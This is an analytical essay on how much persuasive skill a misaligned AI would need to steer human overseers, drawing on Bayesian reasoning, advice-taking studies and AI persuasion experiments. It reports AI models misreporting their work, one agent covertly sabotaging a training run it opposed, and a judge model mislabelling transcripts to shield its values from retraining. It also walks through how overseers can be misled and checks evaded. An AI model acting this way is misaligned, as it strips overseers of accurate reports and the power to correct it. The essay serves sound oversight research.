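# How little persuasive skill a misaligned AI would need to steer its human overseers

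## What it means to steer an overseer, and the degrees of persuasive skill

People who use AI systems for serious work usually make the final decisions themselves. An engineer decides whether to merge the code that an AI agent wrote, an official decides whether to sign the memo it drafted, and the managers of an AI company decide whether to release its next model for sale. An overseer is a person whose job includes approving, correcting or stopping what an AI system does or recommends. Overseers are one of the main protections against a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. But much of what overseers know about an AI's work comes from the AI itself, and a misaligned AI could exploit this. Researchers disagree about how much persuasive skill it would need to do so.

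An AI steers an overseer when it causes them to make a different decision from the one they would have made without its input. For example, suppose a new version of a company's model must pass a safety test before it goes on sale. An AI agent runs the test overnight and reports in the morning that the run finished without errors and the model passed. The manager reads the report and approves the release. If the model in fact failed, and the manager would have held it back had a colleague run the test, then the AI has steered the decision. It did so with a one-sentence report that contained no argument, flattery or threat.

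Real release decisions involve more people. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, specialist teams test the model and write a report, a separate team criticises the report, and two executives then decide what level of safeguards the model needs. Opus 4.6's benchmark scores were roughly high enough that the company could no longer easily use them to rule out a dangerous level of research ability, so the decision rested mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. Staff short of time also used the model to debug the software that evaluated it. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an outside critique, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that a misaligned model could influence the infrastructure meant to measure it.

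A wrong "passed" can happen without a hostile aim. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that oversell their results, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. It draws mostly on its author's own work with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The author blames training that rewards the appearance of success, and sees no coherent plan behind the behaviour.

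An AI that is misaligned in the fuller sense has a reason to prefer one decision over another, because the decision affects something it is pursuing, such as which model ships or what the next one learns. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, built a simulation close to the release case. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as the research agent on a fictional project whose files showed that the project lead had overruled its objection to a planned training run. In the simulation run they describe most fully, the agent secretly altered the job so that the disputed step had no effect, then reported that the training run had completed successfully. It disclosed the change only when the lead asked, at the final release check, whether the summary had left out any local changes. Gemini intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs, while eleven other models did so in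 one of their 220 runs combined. Gemini's rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers had looked for scenarios that bring out failures and Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

In another experiment, which tests the motive more directly, Lynch and colleagues asked AI judges to label whether a different model had followed its operator's instructions. The model had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that the correct label would help train such refusals out of later models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label in 85.6% of calls. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the figure fell to 16.7% on the same transcripts. Judges from other companies mislabelled far less often, though the transcripts involved values that Claude models in particular tend to defend.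 A label is about as simple as a report can be, since the reader sees only one word.

Developers already list this kind of influence among their risks. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes heavily used models that might "adversely influence decision-making" in powerful organisations. The *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, covers the eight pathways to harm that Anthropic considered, including the sabotage of decisions within major governments.

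### Five degrees of skill

An AI could get the manager's approval in several ways, which call for very different amounts of ability.

| Step | What the AI does | In the release case |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | States a claim or recommendation with confidence and no supporting argument | "The model passed the safety test." |
| One-sided case | Gives true arguments for one option and leaves out the case for the alternative | A page of accurate results in favour of release, with no mention of the two tests that crashed |
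| Tailored argument | Picks the arguments that fit what this particular overseer believes and cares about | For a manager who worries about delay, a history of earlier warnings that came to nothing |
| Manipulation | Works through emotional or cognitive weaknesses and not through reasons the person can inspect | Praise for the manager's nerve, then an invented deadline |
| Persuasion beyond any human | Moves people whom no human persuader could move | The manager knows the model failed, has resolved to hold it back, and releases it anyway |

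The order is rough, because crude manipulation can take less skill than a good tailored argument, and an AI can combine several steps in one message. The first row differs from the others because any system that can fill in a status field can make a plain assertion. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) uses "manipulation" more broadly, for everything from rational argument to bribery and threats. Bribes and threats change what the overseer stands to gain or lose, so they don't belong on a scale of persuasion.

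Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, ranks persuaders rather than techniques. The tiers run from the median human through the median professional and the best humans to "genuinely superhuman" persuasion, which means doing meaningfully better than the best people in several important respects. In October 2026, Linch guessed that AIs were somewhere between the first two tiers overall, even though they had beaten expert persuaders in some laboratory studies. If that is right, no existing system fits the last row of the table, but current systems can at least attempt what the other four rows describe.

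An AI at any level of persuasive skill can use either false statements or slanted ones. Dassanayake and colleagues call a false supporting claim explicit deception, and the selective omission of contrary evidence implicit deception. If a model failed its tests, anyone who opens the test log can see that "The model passed" is false. "The model passed all forty tests we ran" may be true even though the agent dropped a forty-first test. A reviewer can check every word of that sentence and find nothing wrong, because it doesn't mention the dropped test.

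Much of the misleading behaviour on record is slanted in this way. Gemini's summary in the simulation accurately reported the completed run and the stable training figures but left out the alteration. The Redwood author had not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, and found that a model which had just presented unfinished work as complete would usually admit the gap when asked whether it had carried out the full instructions. A direct question forces the AI to either disclose what it left out or lie outright, but someone has to think to ask it. Some systems do lie outright, as the mislabelling judges did.

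### The guard and the trusted adviser

For a long time, the standard picture of a persuasive AI was one that could talk its way past a guard. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was arguing with people who wanted to keep such a system in a sealed computer, with one text channel to its programmers. They could not imagine anything it might say that would persuade them to let it out. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private chat. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to keep talking for at least two hours and would collect a small sum, $10 in the first game, for keeping the AI in. Neither player could reveal afterwards what they had said. Yudkowsky won both games that year. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported playing three more against people who had offered to stake thousands of dollars, winning the first and losing the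 next two.

Three wins in five games with secret transcripts prove little, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The rules he wrote after the second game are more informative. The gatekeeper has sole power over the release, knows what the AI wants, and must let it out voluntarily. The AI does not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release it in answer to some other question, or by getting them to accept a complicated blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape. These rules suit the claim in dispute, that an AI could overcome a determined person through text alone. They also exclude the manager in the release case, who does not know there is anything to resist.

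In October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected "superhuman persuasion" to arrive well before superhuman general intelligence, in a post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that less skill would be enough, because an AI somewhat better than human persuaders could recruit human helpers and take power through them, as some dictators did. One reader doubted that AI would reach even this level early. The reader argued that persuading others has long mattered to human reproduction, so evolution has tuned the human mind for it far more than for mathematics.

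Two years later, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), Altman worried instead about a model that the whole world talks to and that "just subtly convinces you of something", with no intention behind it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, answered that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. That is a fair point about people who already hold a view, but a manager waiting for a test result has not formed one yet.

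*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), a post by Cody Rushing on the forum LessWrong, sets out the newer picture in full. Rushing argues that someone with a highly capable AI adviser has good reason to believe it, because its advice has been good and because colleagues and rivals who trust theirs move faster. The salesman people imagine when they think about persuasion is therefore the wrong model, since a customer expects a pitch and has reason to discount it. Whether the adviser can mislead someone then depends on whether that person notices something is wrong and cares enough about the truth to pursue it.

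Rushing gives the example of a busy politician whose AI reports that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The politician once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state paid $40 million for emergency repairs. Over a month, a remark from the chief of staff, a think-tank report, and many letters from constituents seem to support the accusation. Most of this evidence traces back to the same AI. When asked for evidence on the other side, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments available. The accusation is surprising, but so were many earlier claims that proved true, and nothing about this one looks different.

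In the post, Rushing assumes AI systems that outperform people at every remote job, a worst case for alignment, and no countermeasures. Rushing expects such an AI to get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as dropping a trusted colleague, but does not expect it to convince them that 1+1=3, and doubts that a misaligned AI would need to.

The post offers an argument and a story, with no experiment behind them. The persuasion in the story goes well beyond plain assertion and includes a fabricated report and an inbox full of synthetic letters, which take effort and reach, if not eloquence. One commenter, who compared such AIs with human technical advisers, objected that the post hardly depends on persuasive ability and that "temptation to defer" would be a better name for the problem. Rushing had already partly conceded this, replying that the persuasion capability may not need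 to be "that good" when most of the influence comes from trust and control over information.

Deference here means adopting an adviser's answer because the adviser gave it, without judging it independently. This is often sensible, but it becomes overreliance when the person accepts wrong advice. Automation bias is the related habit of relying on what an automated aid reports, or fails to report, instead of looking for other evidence. For example, a manager might see no warning in an automated morning report and conclude that there was nothing to warn about.

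### Which step, which decision, which check

Which step on the scale an AI must reach to steer its overseers depends on the decision and on the checks in place. If nobody verifies the AI's report, a plain assertion is enough to get a failed model released. But if a second team reruns the test on its own equipment and the manager waits for its result, even a brilliant argument may achieve nothing.

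Decisions differ in how surprising the AI's claim is and in whether anyone later finds out if it was right. Some give ground-truth feedback, meaning that the overseer soon learns whether the advice was correct. This requires a question with a definite answer, such as whether a model passed a given test. Others are judgment calls, such as whether a borderline result justifies a month's delay. These have more than one defensible answer, so no later check can show the decision to be an error. An AI that sways a hundred such decisions may leave no single mistake for anyone to find.

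Two numbers recur in the experiments. The follow rate is the share of decisions in which a person chooses the option the AI favours, and the catch rate is the share of bad AI actions or claims that a reviewer detects. A follow rate needs a baseline before it says anything about steering:

steering effect = share choosing the option with the AI's input − share choosing it without

If 60 of 100 managers would have approved the release without the AI's report and 85 approve it after reading the report, the follow rate is 85% and the steering effect is 25 percentage points.

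Two kinds of safety measure depend on how much persuasive skill an AI needs to steer its overseers. The first is a control protocol, a set of procedures meant to keep an AI's use safe even if the AI is misaligned, for example by sending its riskier actions to a human reviewer. Its protection depends on how often the reviewer catches harmful actions, and the AI may have written the explanation that the reviewer reads. The second is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires extra safeguards. For example, Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 against a threshold in its policy for the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. A persuasion threshold set at a high level of skill would not be triggered by an AI that steers its overseers with much less.

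## Why a reliable adviser's plain statement carries weight

Believing an adviser who is usually right is ordinary good reasoning. Suppose an AI whose reports have nearly always been accurate tells a manager that a model passed its safety test. The manager should become more confident that the model passed, even though the report contains no argument. How much more confident depends on how likely a pass seemed beforehand and how reliable the AI is, and the manager can calculate it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

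### How far a bare claim should move a belief

Take a question with a yes-or-no answer, and an adviser who is right with probability a, whichever answer is true. Someone gives a claim probability p, and then the adviser asserts it. Either the claim is true and the adviser is right, which has probability p × a, or it is false and the adviser is wrong, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − a). Dividing the first by the second gives the new odds:

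posterior odds = p/(1 − p) × a/(1 − a)

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The first factor is the odds before the adviser spoke. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the adviser is to assert the claim if it is true than if it is false.

If an adviser is right 95% of the time (the numbers here and in the worked examples below are invented), its assertion has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19. A claim that the listener gave a 10% chance goes from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 19 to 9, or about 68%. A claim that started at 1% reaches only about 16%. So a plain assertion can settle an open question, such as whether a routine test passed, but it can't make a sensible person believe something absurd. This fits Rushing's guess that even a very capable AI could not persuade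 people that 1+1=3. But as advisers become more reliable, fewer claims are too absurd to believe on their word. If the adviser is right 99% of the time, the 1% claim rises to 50%.

Further evidence multiplies the odds again. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), an ideal reasoner should reach the same conclusion whether independent pieces of evidence arrive one by one or all together. If two independent advisers, each right 95% of the time, both vouched for the claim, its probability would rise from 1% to about 78%. The seemingly separate sources in Rushing's story of the politician can't be combined this way, because one AI was behind most of them.

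The formula also shows when to give up one's own answer. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026), a paper about training language models to weigh testimony, derives the rule that someone with confidence p in an answer should switch to the opposite one only if the source's reliability is greater than p. An overseer who is 80% sure should therefore defer to an AI that is right 95% of the time. The source's prestige should not matter, so in the paper's test cases the right choice is to follow an anonymous commenter whose audited accuracy is 90% and ignore a senior expert whose audited accuracy is 50%.

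Philosophers disagree about whether an authority's view should replace one's own reasons or be weighed along with them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that an AI's output should be weighed, contributing to a judgment rather than pre-empting it. Bayes' rule also supports weighing, because it multiplies the listener's prior odds by the strength of the adviser's evidence. But when the adviser is right 99% of the time, the listener's own view outweighs the adviser's word only if the listener already thought the claim less than 1% likely. At that level of reliability, a listener would act nearly the same way under either position on most questions.

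### An adviser with a stake in the answer

The calculation so far treats errors as random, but a misaligned AI's errors may not be. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI is trying to get this particular claim believed and would assert it whether or not it is true. Otherwise, the AI answers with its usual 95% accuracy. It asserts the claim with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.96 if the claim is true, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24 if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 4, so the assertion raises the claim's probability from 10% to only about 31%.

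| Belief before the assertion | Right 95% of the time, random errors | Right 99% of the time, random errors | Right 95% of the time, but a 20% chance of asserting the claim regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 80% |
| 10% | 68% | 92% | 31% |
| 1% | 16% | 50% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 0.4% |

Making the AI more accurate would restore little of the lost weight. Even if it never made an honest mistake, the likelihood ratio would rise only to 5, because there would still be a 20% chance that it deliberately made the statement regardless of the truth. But a statement that goes against the AI's suspected interest keeps its full weight. If the manager suspects that the AI wants the model released, and the AI reports that the model failed, the ratio is 0.76 to 0.04, which is 19 again.

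To apply the discount, an overseer has to know which claims the AI has a stake in, and a good record helps little with that. Suppose one adviser is always honest and another is honest except when a certain rare decision comes up. Their records on a thousand ordinary questions would be the same, so those records can't help an overseer tell them apart. Even if one of the thousand answers were a deliberate falsehood, measured accuracy would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point. In the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, a real model's reliability depended on what its labels would be used for.

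Economists have studied the same problem with human advisers. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled a person deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser earns credibility by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and can sometimes gain by using that credibility to mislead. *The Confidence Game* (2026) applies this kind of model to an AI agent that states how confident it is and gains whenever the user delegates a task to it, so it must weigh immediate reward against its future reputation.

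Concern for its reputation restrains an adviser only if someone would discover a falsehood and the adviser would still need to be trusted afterwards. A falsehood about a judgment call may never be discovered, and an AI that cares mainly about one decision may not need trust once that decision has gone its way. Rewarding honest forecasts may not solve this either. *The Confidence Game* surveys work on scoring rules, which reward forecasters in a way that makes honesty their best policy, and some of the guarantees fail when the forecaster has a stake in the decision.

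People also apply an adviser's good record to tasks it doesn't cover. In controlled simulations, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that users carried their beliefs about an AI from one task to the next, whereas under the paper's rational benchmark they would have formed new beliefs for each task. This does little harm when the adviser is honest, because skill at one task often partly predicts skill at another. But if the adviser is a misaligned AI, people extend the trust it earned on routine work to the few decisions where it has a reason to lie.

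### When to act, and when to check

A change of belief steers a decision only if it carries the person past the point at which they would act. That point depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If acting on a false claim costs F, and failing to act on a true one costs M, then acting is better on average when

credence > F/(F + M)

where credence is the probability the person now gives the claim. Suppose that releasing a model that failed its test would cost the company nine times as much as holding back a model that passed. The manager should then release only if at least 90% sure of a pass. A manager who starts at 60% and treats the AI's errors as random reaches about 97% on reading the report, and releases. A manager with the 20% suspicion reaches about 86% and waits. But if a wrong release costs only twice as much as a needless delay, the threshold drops to 67%, and even the suspicious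 manager should release on the AI's word. When mistakes are cheap, an adviser can be under some suspicion and still get its way.

Managers can also check before they decide. Leaving aside checks that miss the error, a check is worth making when

chance of error × loss from the error > cost of checking

Suppose rerunning a test costs $500 and acting on a wrong report costs $20,000. The rerun is worth the money whenever the chance of error is above 2.5%. If 5% of an AI's reports are wrong, the expected loss from acting on an unchecked report is $1,000, so the manager should rerun the test. If the error rate falls to 1%, the expected loss is $200 and the rerun looks like a waste of money. Reruns will keep looking wasteful, because 99 in 100 will find nothing wrong.

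That calculation uses the AI's average error rate and the loss from a typical error, but a misaligned AI could choose to lie when the loss would be greatest. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that today's report is a deliberate falsehood that would cost $10 million, the expected loss from that risk alone is $10,000, or twenty times the cost of the check, and the AI's record might not reveal the risk. An overseer who stops checking also stops collecting the evidence behind the 1% estimate.

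Checking advice takes attention as well as money. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out that people have limited time and mental capacity, and may accept a model's output without checking it when a task demands too much of them. The effort of weighing advice can also make people less willing to accept it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI's help. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less of the advice as the session went on, even though all of it was sound. The researchers attribute the decline to the growing effort of reconciling the advice with participants' own judgment.

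A warning that the AI may be wrong doesn't necessarily make people check more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment with several ways of displaying an AI's uncertainty about its answers. Attaching the uncertainty to relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they took the display as a substitute for looking elsewhere.

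### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists usually measure the pull of advice with the judge-adviser experiment. The participant, or judge, estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise their own. The researchers calculate

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate)/(advice − initial estimate)

A judge who first guesses 300 km, sees an adviser's estimate of 400 km and settles on 340 km has given the advice a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it outright.

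*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's. Moving halfway would usually reduce error the most if the adviser's estimate is independent and as good as their own, so people tend to undervalue advice. The true average may be lower, because there were signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, and the usual scoring counts a move away from the advice as zero.

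In the same analysis, the adviser's apparent quality was the only feature that independently affected the overall weight judges gave to advice. Judges moved 48% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested a high-quality adviser, 37% when it was neutral and 32% when it suggested a poor one. When the description was neutral, they moved 35% of the way on questions with an objective answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. This is awkward for oversight because people relied most on advice where it is hardest to show later that the advice was wrong.

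The average weight people give to advice can also mislead. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats a warning from the psychologists Soll and Larrick that an average may hide a mixture of strategies. If four judges in ten adopt the advice outright and six ignore it, the average weight is 0.4, although nobody has moved 40% of the way toward the advice. An overseer who must approve or refuse cannot choose a point in between, so a modest average weight in the laboratory could correspond to a large share of changed decisions.

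*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two of the proposed explanations for why people discount advice. One is that they stay too close to their first estimate, and the other is that they can see their own reasons but not the adviser's. Participants in the experiment must form an estimate before they receive advice, so the laboratory figures may understate how readily a manager with no prior view would accept an overnight report.

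People still discount advice even when they have good information about the adviser. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers, and compared their choices with those of a Bayesian model that had the same information. In the first experiment, participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.36, although the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants. They gave less than half the weight even to an adviser designed to be right 20 percentage points more often than they were. Following that adviser more closely would have raised their final accuracy by another 12 points. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants how accurate and how confident each adviser was, and the errors remained.

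So people defer to advisers less than the Bayesian argument alone might suggest. On ordinary questions they give a good adviser too little weight, which protects them somewhat against a bad one but also wastes good advice.

### Confidence as a substitute for a track record

Listeners often don't know how reliable an adviser is, so they use the adviser's confidence as a guide. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) tested this "confidence heuristic", under which people express more confidence the more they know, and are more persuasive the more confidence they express. In one experiment, pairs had to decide which of two shapes was closer in size to a target, and only one partner had a target that made the answer clear. The pair settled on that partner's answer in 86% of trials and on the other's in 8%. Another experiment found similar effects when pairs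 communicated by instant message, so the effect doesn't require tone of voice or body language. But the pairs could talk freely, so some of the effect may come from what they said about the shapes rather than from their confidence.

The heuristic works well between people who want the same outcome. Both partners in these pairs earned most by agreeing on the right answer, so neither had a reason to bluff. Pulford and colleagues contrast this with a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car is good for five more years, and whose customer knows that their interests differ. A misaligned AI's interests would also differ from its overseer's, but the overseer would believe they were the same.

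Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested the effects of an adviser's confidence and accuracy separately. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with advice from fictional advisers said to have seen the whole body. Some advisers claimed about 95% confidence and others about 30%, and each was either right about every photograph or wrong about every one. Without feedback, participants weighted confident advisers' advice at 0.93 and hesitant advisers' at 0.60, and accuracy made no difference. When participants learned after each photograph how the adviser had done, accuracy mattered and confidence had no significant effect, though participants still weighted advice from the advisers who were always wrong at 0.53.

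People in a third group could win up to two lottery tickets on each photograph and could give up one to get feedback. They chose feedback about 22% of the time. Over five photographs, people with a hesitant adviser chose it 1.58 times on average and people with a confident one 0.63 times, whether or not the adviser was accurate. Confidence made the advice more persuasive and also discouraged people from finding out whether it was good.

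An AI's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, even when the AI has no hostile aim. Ibrahim and colleagues describe language models as defaulting to confident, fluent prose while being unable to express uncertainty reliably. In Bayesian terms, a listener who takes "95% sure" at face value lets the adviser choose the value of a. The dots experiment suggests that people do something like this over repeated encounters. Zonca and colleagues found that participants responded about as strongly to an adviser's average confidence as to its accuracy, even though confidence can't show which answers are right when the adviser is confident about all of them.

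### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

Most judge-adviser studies concern human advice, and people may not treat an AI's advice the same way. Researchers have found evidence of both "algorithm aversion", the tendency to ignore accurate recommendations because they come from a machine, and "algorithm appreciation", the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than on a person's. Ibrahim and colleagues list past errors, poor explanations and general unease with automation among the possible causes of aversion. In earlier research that Wolczynski and colleagues review, professional forecasters showed much less algorithm appreciation than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

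The choice of human adviser probably explains part of the disagreement. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants making forecasts gave a weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used other participants as the human advisers, and people relied on the AI 83% of the time and on the humans 65%. The two studies use different measures, but together they suggest that people give an AI's advice about as much weight as an expert's and more than a peer's.

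People don't always act on a reliable adviser's statement. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) gave people an AI's verdict on the credibility of news stories. Readers who correctly weighed the AI's accuracy against their own would all have followed the verdict, but the participants followed it only in part. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants chose how much of a sum of money to give to charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a human adviser's, yet their donations were no different from those of people who had received no advice. How much to give depends partly on one's values, and an adviser's record of being right about facts has little bearing on those.

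## Experiments with plain and mistaken AI answers

The most direct test of plain assertion is to show people an AI's wrong answer without reasons and count how many adopt it. Jones and colleagues included a condition like this in the third of their four experiments, and another in which people could talk to the AI. The bare answer changed some minds, but a short conversation changed more than twice as many.

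### A bare answer against a short conversation

All four experiments had the same structure. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then received advice on five of the questions and could change their minds. The adviser built up a track record over the first four rounds by backing the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth round, the test round, it always opposed the participant's answer. The AI advisers were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and, in the last experiment, GPT-5. The researchers told them which answer to defend, asked them to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to say false things.

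In the third experiment, with 420 undergraduates, the AI had to talk people out of a right answer they felt nearly sure of. The test question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, on average 95%. Some participants could exchange messages with the AI for up to five minutes. The others saw a single line saying the other option was correct, and could not reply. Half of each group learned after every round whether the advice had been right.

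| The AI's record over the first four rounds | Adopted the wrong answer after a bare statement | Adopted it after a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, with feedback | 25% | 67% |
| Always wrong, with feedback | 6% | 21% |
| Always right, no feedback | 19% | 38% |
| Always wrong, no feedback | 16% | 48% |
| All participants | 17% | 42% |

Based on participants' confidence, the researchers estimated that about 3% would have switched by chance. That puts the steering effect at roughly 14 percentage points for the bare statement and 39 for the conversation. Argument therefore adds a lot when someone already holds a firm view. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that misaligned AIs need little skill, which is that a confident sentence would work about as well as anything else.

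Still, one person in six gave up a correct answer they were confident in because one line of text contradicted it. Bayes' rule gives little reason to expect a much higher share. Someone who is 95% sure of their own answer gives the rival answer a 5% chance, and hearing it from an adviser who is right 95% of the time would raise that only to 50%. These participants had no assurance that the AI was that accurate, and many had good reason to doubt it.

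Jones and colleagues did not test the bare statement on questions that people were unsure about, where it should work best. Their first two experiments used such questions in the test round, with average confidence a little over 20%, but tested only conversations. People switched as the AI intended 84% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. It is unknown how much of that effect a bare statement could have achieved.

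The conversations took little time or skill. In the first experiment, they averaged 1.2 minutes and about six messages. GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI has since retired it. When the AI advisers defended a wrong answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations, so the difference between the two columns mostly reflects the effect of about a minute of argument based on false claims. An AI that flattered the participant in its first message was more likely to succeed, and one that appealed to authority was less likely to. These tactics were not assigned at random, so they may not have caused the difference. Longer conversations were no more persuasive than shorter ones.

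### What a good record did

With feedback, people learned which AI to trust. In the third experiment's conversations, the always-right AI persuaded 67% of participants and the always-wrong one persuaded 21%. Without feedback, they persuaded 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. The earlier experiments showed the same pattern on questions people were unsure about. With feedback, the always-right AI succeeded in 95% of test rounds and the always-wrong one in 61%. Without it, they succeeded in 90% and 89%.

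These results are usually good news about feedback, but the 67% figure suggests that feedback can also make people easier to mislead. Every participant in that test faced a wrong answer, and an AI with a perfect record persuaded 67% of them to accept it. When participants had no proof of the record, the same AI persuaded only 38%. Each figure comes from about 50 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the gap is what one would expect if feedback protects people from an adviser that is often wrong but makes them more vulnerable to one that is honest until a decision that matters to its goals.

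People also trusted the AI before it had any track record. In the fourth experiment, which recruited American adults online, AI advisers prevailed 83% of the time over all rounds and human advisers 65%. In the first round, among people who disagreed with their adviser, the AI prevailed 83% of the time and the humans 50%. A perfect record helped the AI far more than it helped the humans. In the test round, AIs that had always been right prevailed 90% of the time, compared with 55% for those that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

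The human advisers were fellow participants with no special knowledge of the questions, and some gave muddled reasons for right answers. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. The experiment therefore compares a fluent AI with amateurs, and does not show how the AI would compare with a specialist colleague. The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised that it was an AI.

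Jones and colleagues pooled the rounds in which an adviser's record could not have given the answer away, and found that AI advisers succeeded 81% of the time when they argued for the truth and 71% when they argued for a falsehood. Nearly all of the truth's advantage came from people who were already confident. The researchers' statistical model estimates the advantage at about 1 percentage point for someone 50% sure of their answer and 17 points for someone 90% sure. Bare statements showed no such advantage in the early rounds without feedback, where people adopted 25% of the true statements that contradicted their answers and 32% of the false ones. In a conversation, people can notice that a story doesn't make sense, but only if they know something about the subject. Confidence was a weak sign of knowledge, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were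 wrong.

Participants were also poor at telling mistakes from deliberate deception. After learning that their AI had been repeatedly wrong, they gave 5.7 on a seven-point scale to the idea that it had made mistakes, and 5.9 to the idea that someone had instructed it to mislead them, which was true. An overseer who catches a misaligned AI in a falsehood might likewise report a bug and keep using it.

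### When people would otherwise say "I don't know"

Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had to pick one of two answers, but an overseer can usually also decline to decide until more is known. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments, with 3,132 people, that measured how an AI's answer affects whether people decline to decide.

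The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, so language models tend to make them up. Step 3.5 Flash, the model in the experiments, almost always got the answers wrong. One reply had Monica driving a 2007 Fiat 500, but her car is a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. The researchers had asked the model to answer briefly, so participants read something close to a plain assertion, with perhaps an extra detail or two.

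In the first experiment, people without an AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. In the repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The fourth study, with 853 people, showed the AI's answer next to every question, whether or not participants wanted it. Some participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining to answer.

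| Condition | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

The first two columns of figures come from the study, and the last is the remainder. With no money at stake, a sentence or two from the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 54 percentage points. About 34 of those points correspond to the fall in "I don't know" responses and about 20 to the fall in right answers. So some people must have dropped a correct answer, or one they would have reached, in favour of the AI's made-up one.

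In the three later studies combined, people with no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without the AI and 9.2% with it. In the one study that measured confidence, the average on a 100-point scale rose with the AI from 29.6 to 75.9 when no money was at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was. Confidence was highest in the group that did worst, so an overseer's own sense of certainty would not have warned them that they were wrong.

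Having money at stake helped somewhat. In the two studies where people chose whether to consult the AI, those with money at stake consulted it less often, on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in one study and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the other. They also gave more right answers than those who consulted it with no money at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the presence of an AI would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but it did not in any of the three studies. Stakes made people slightly more willing to say it, by a similar amount with and without the AI, though in the first of these studies the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

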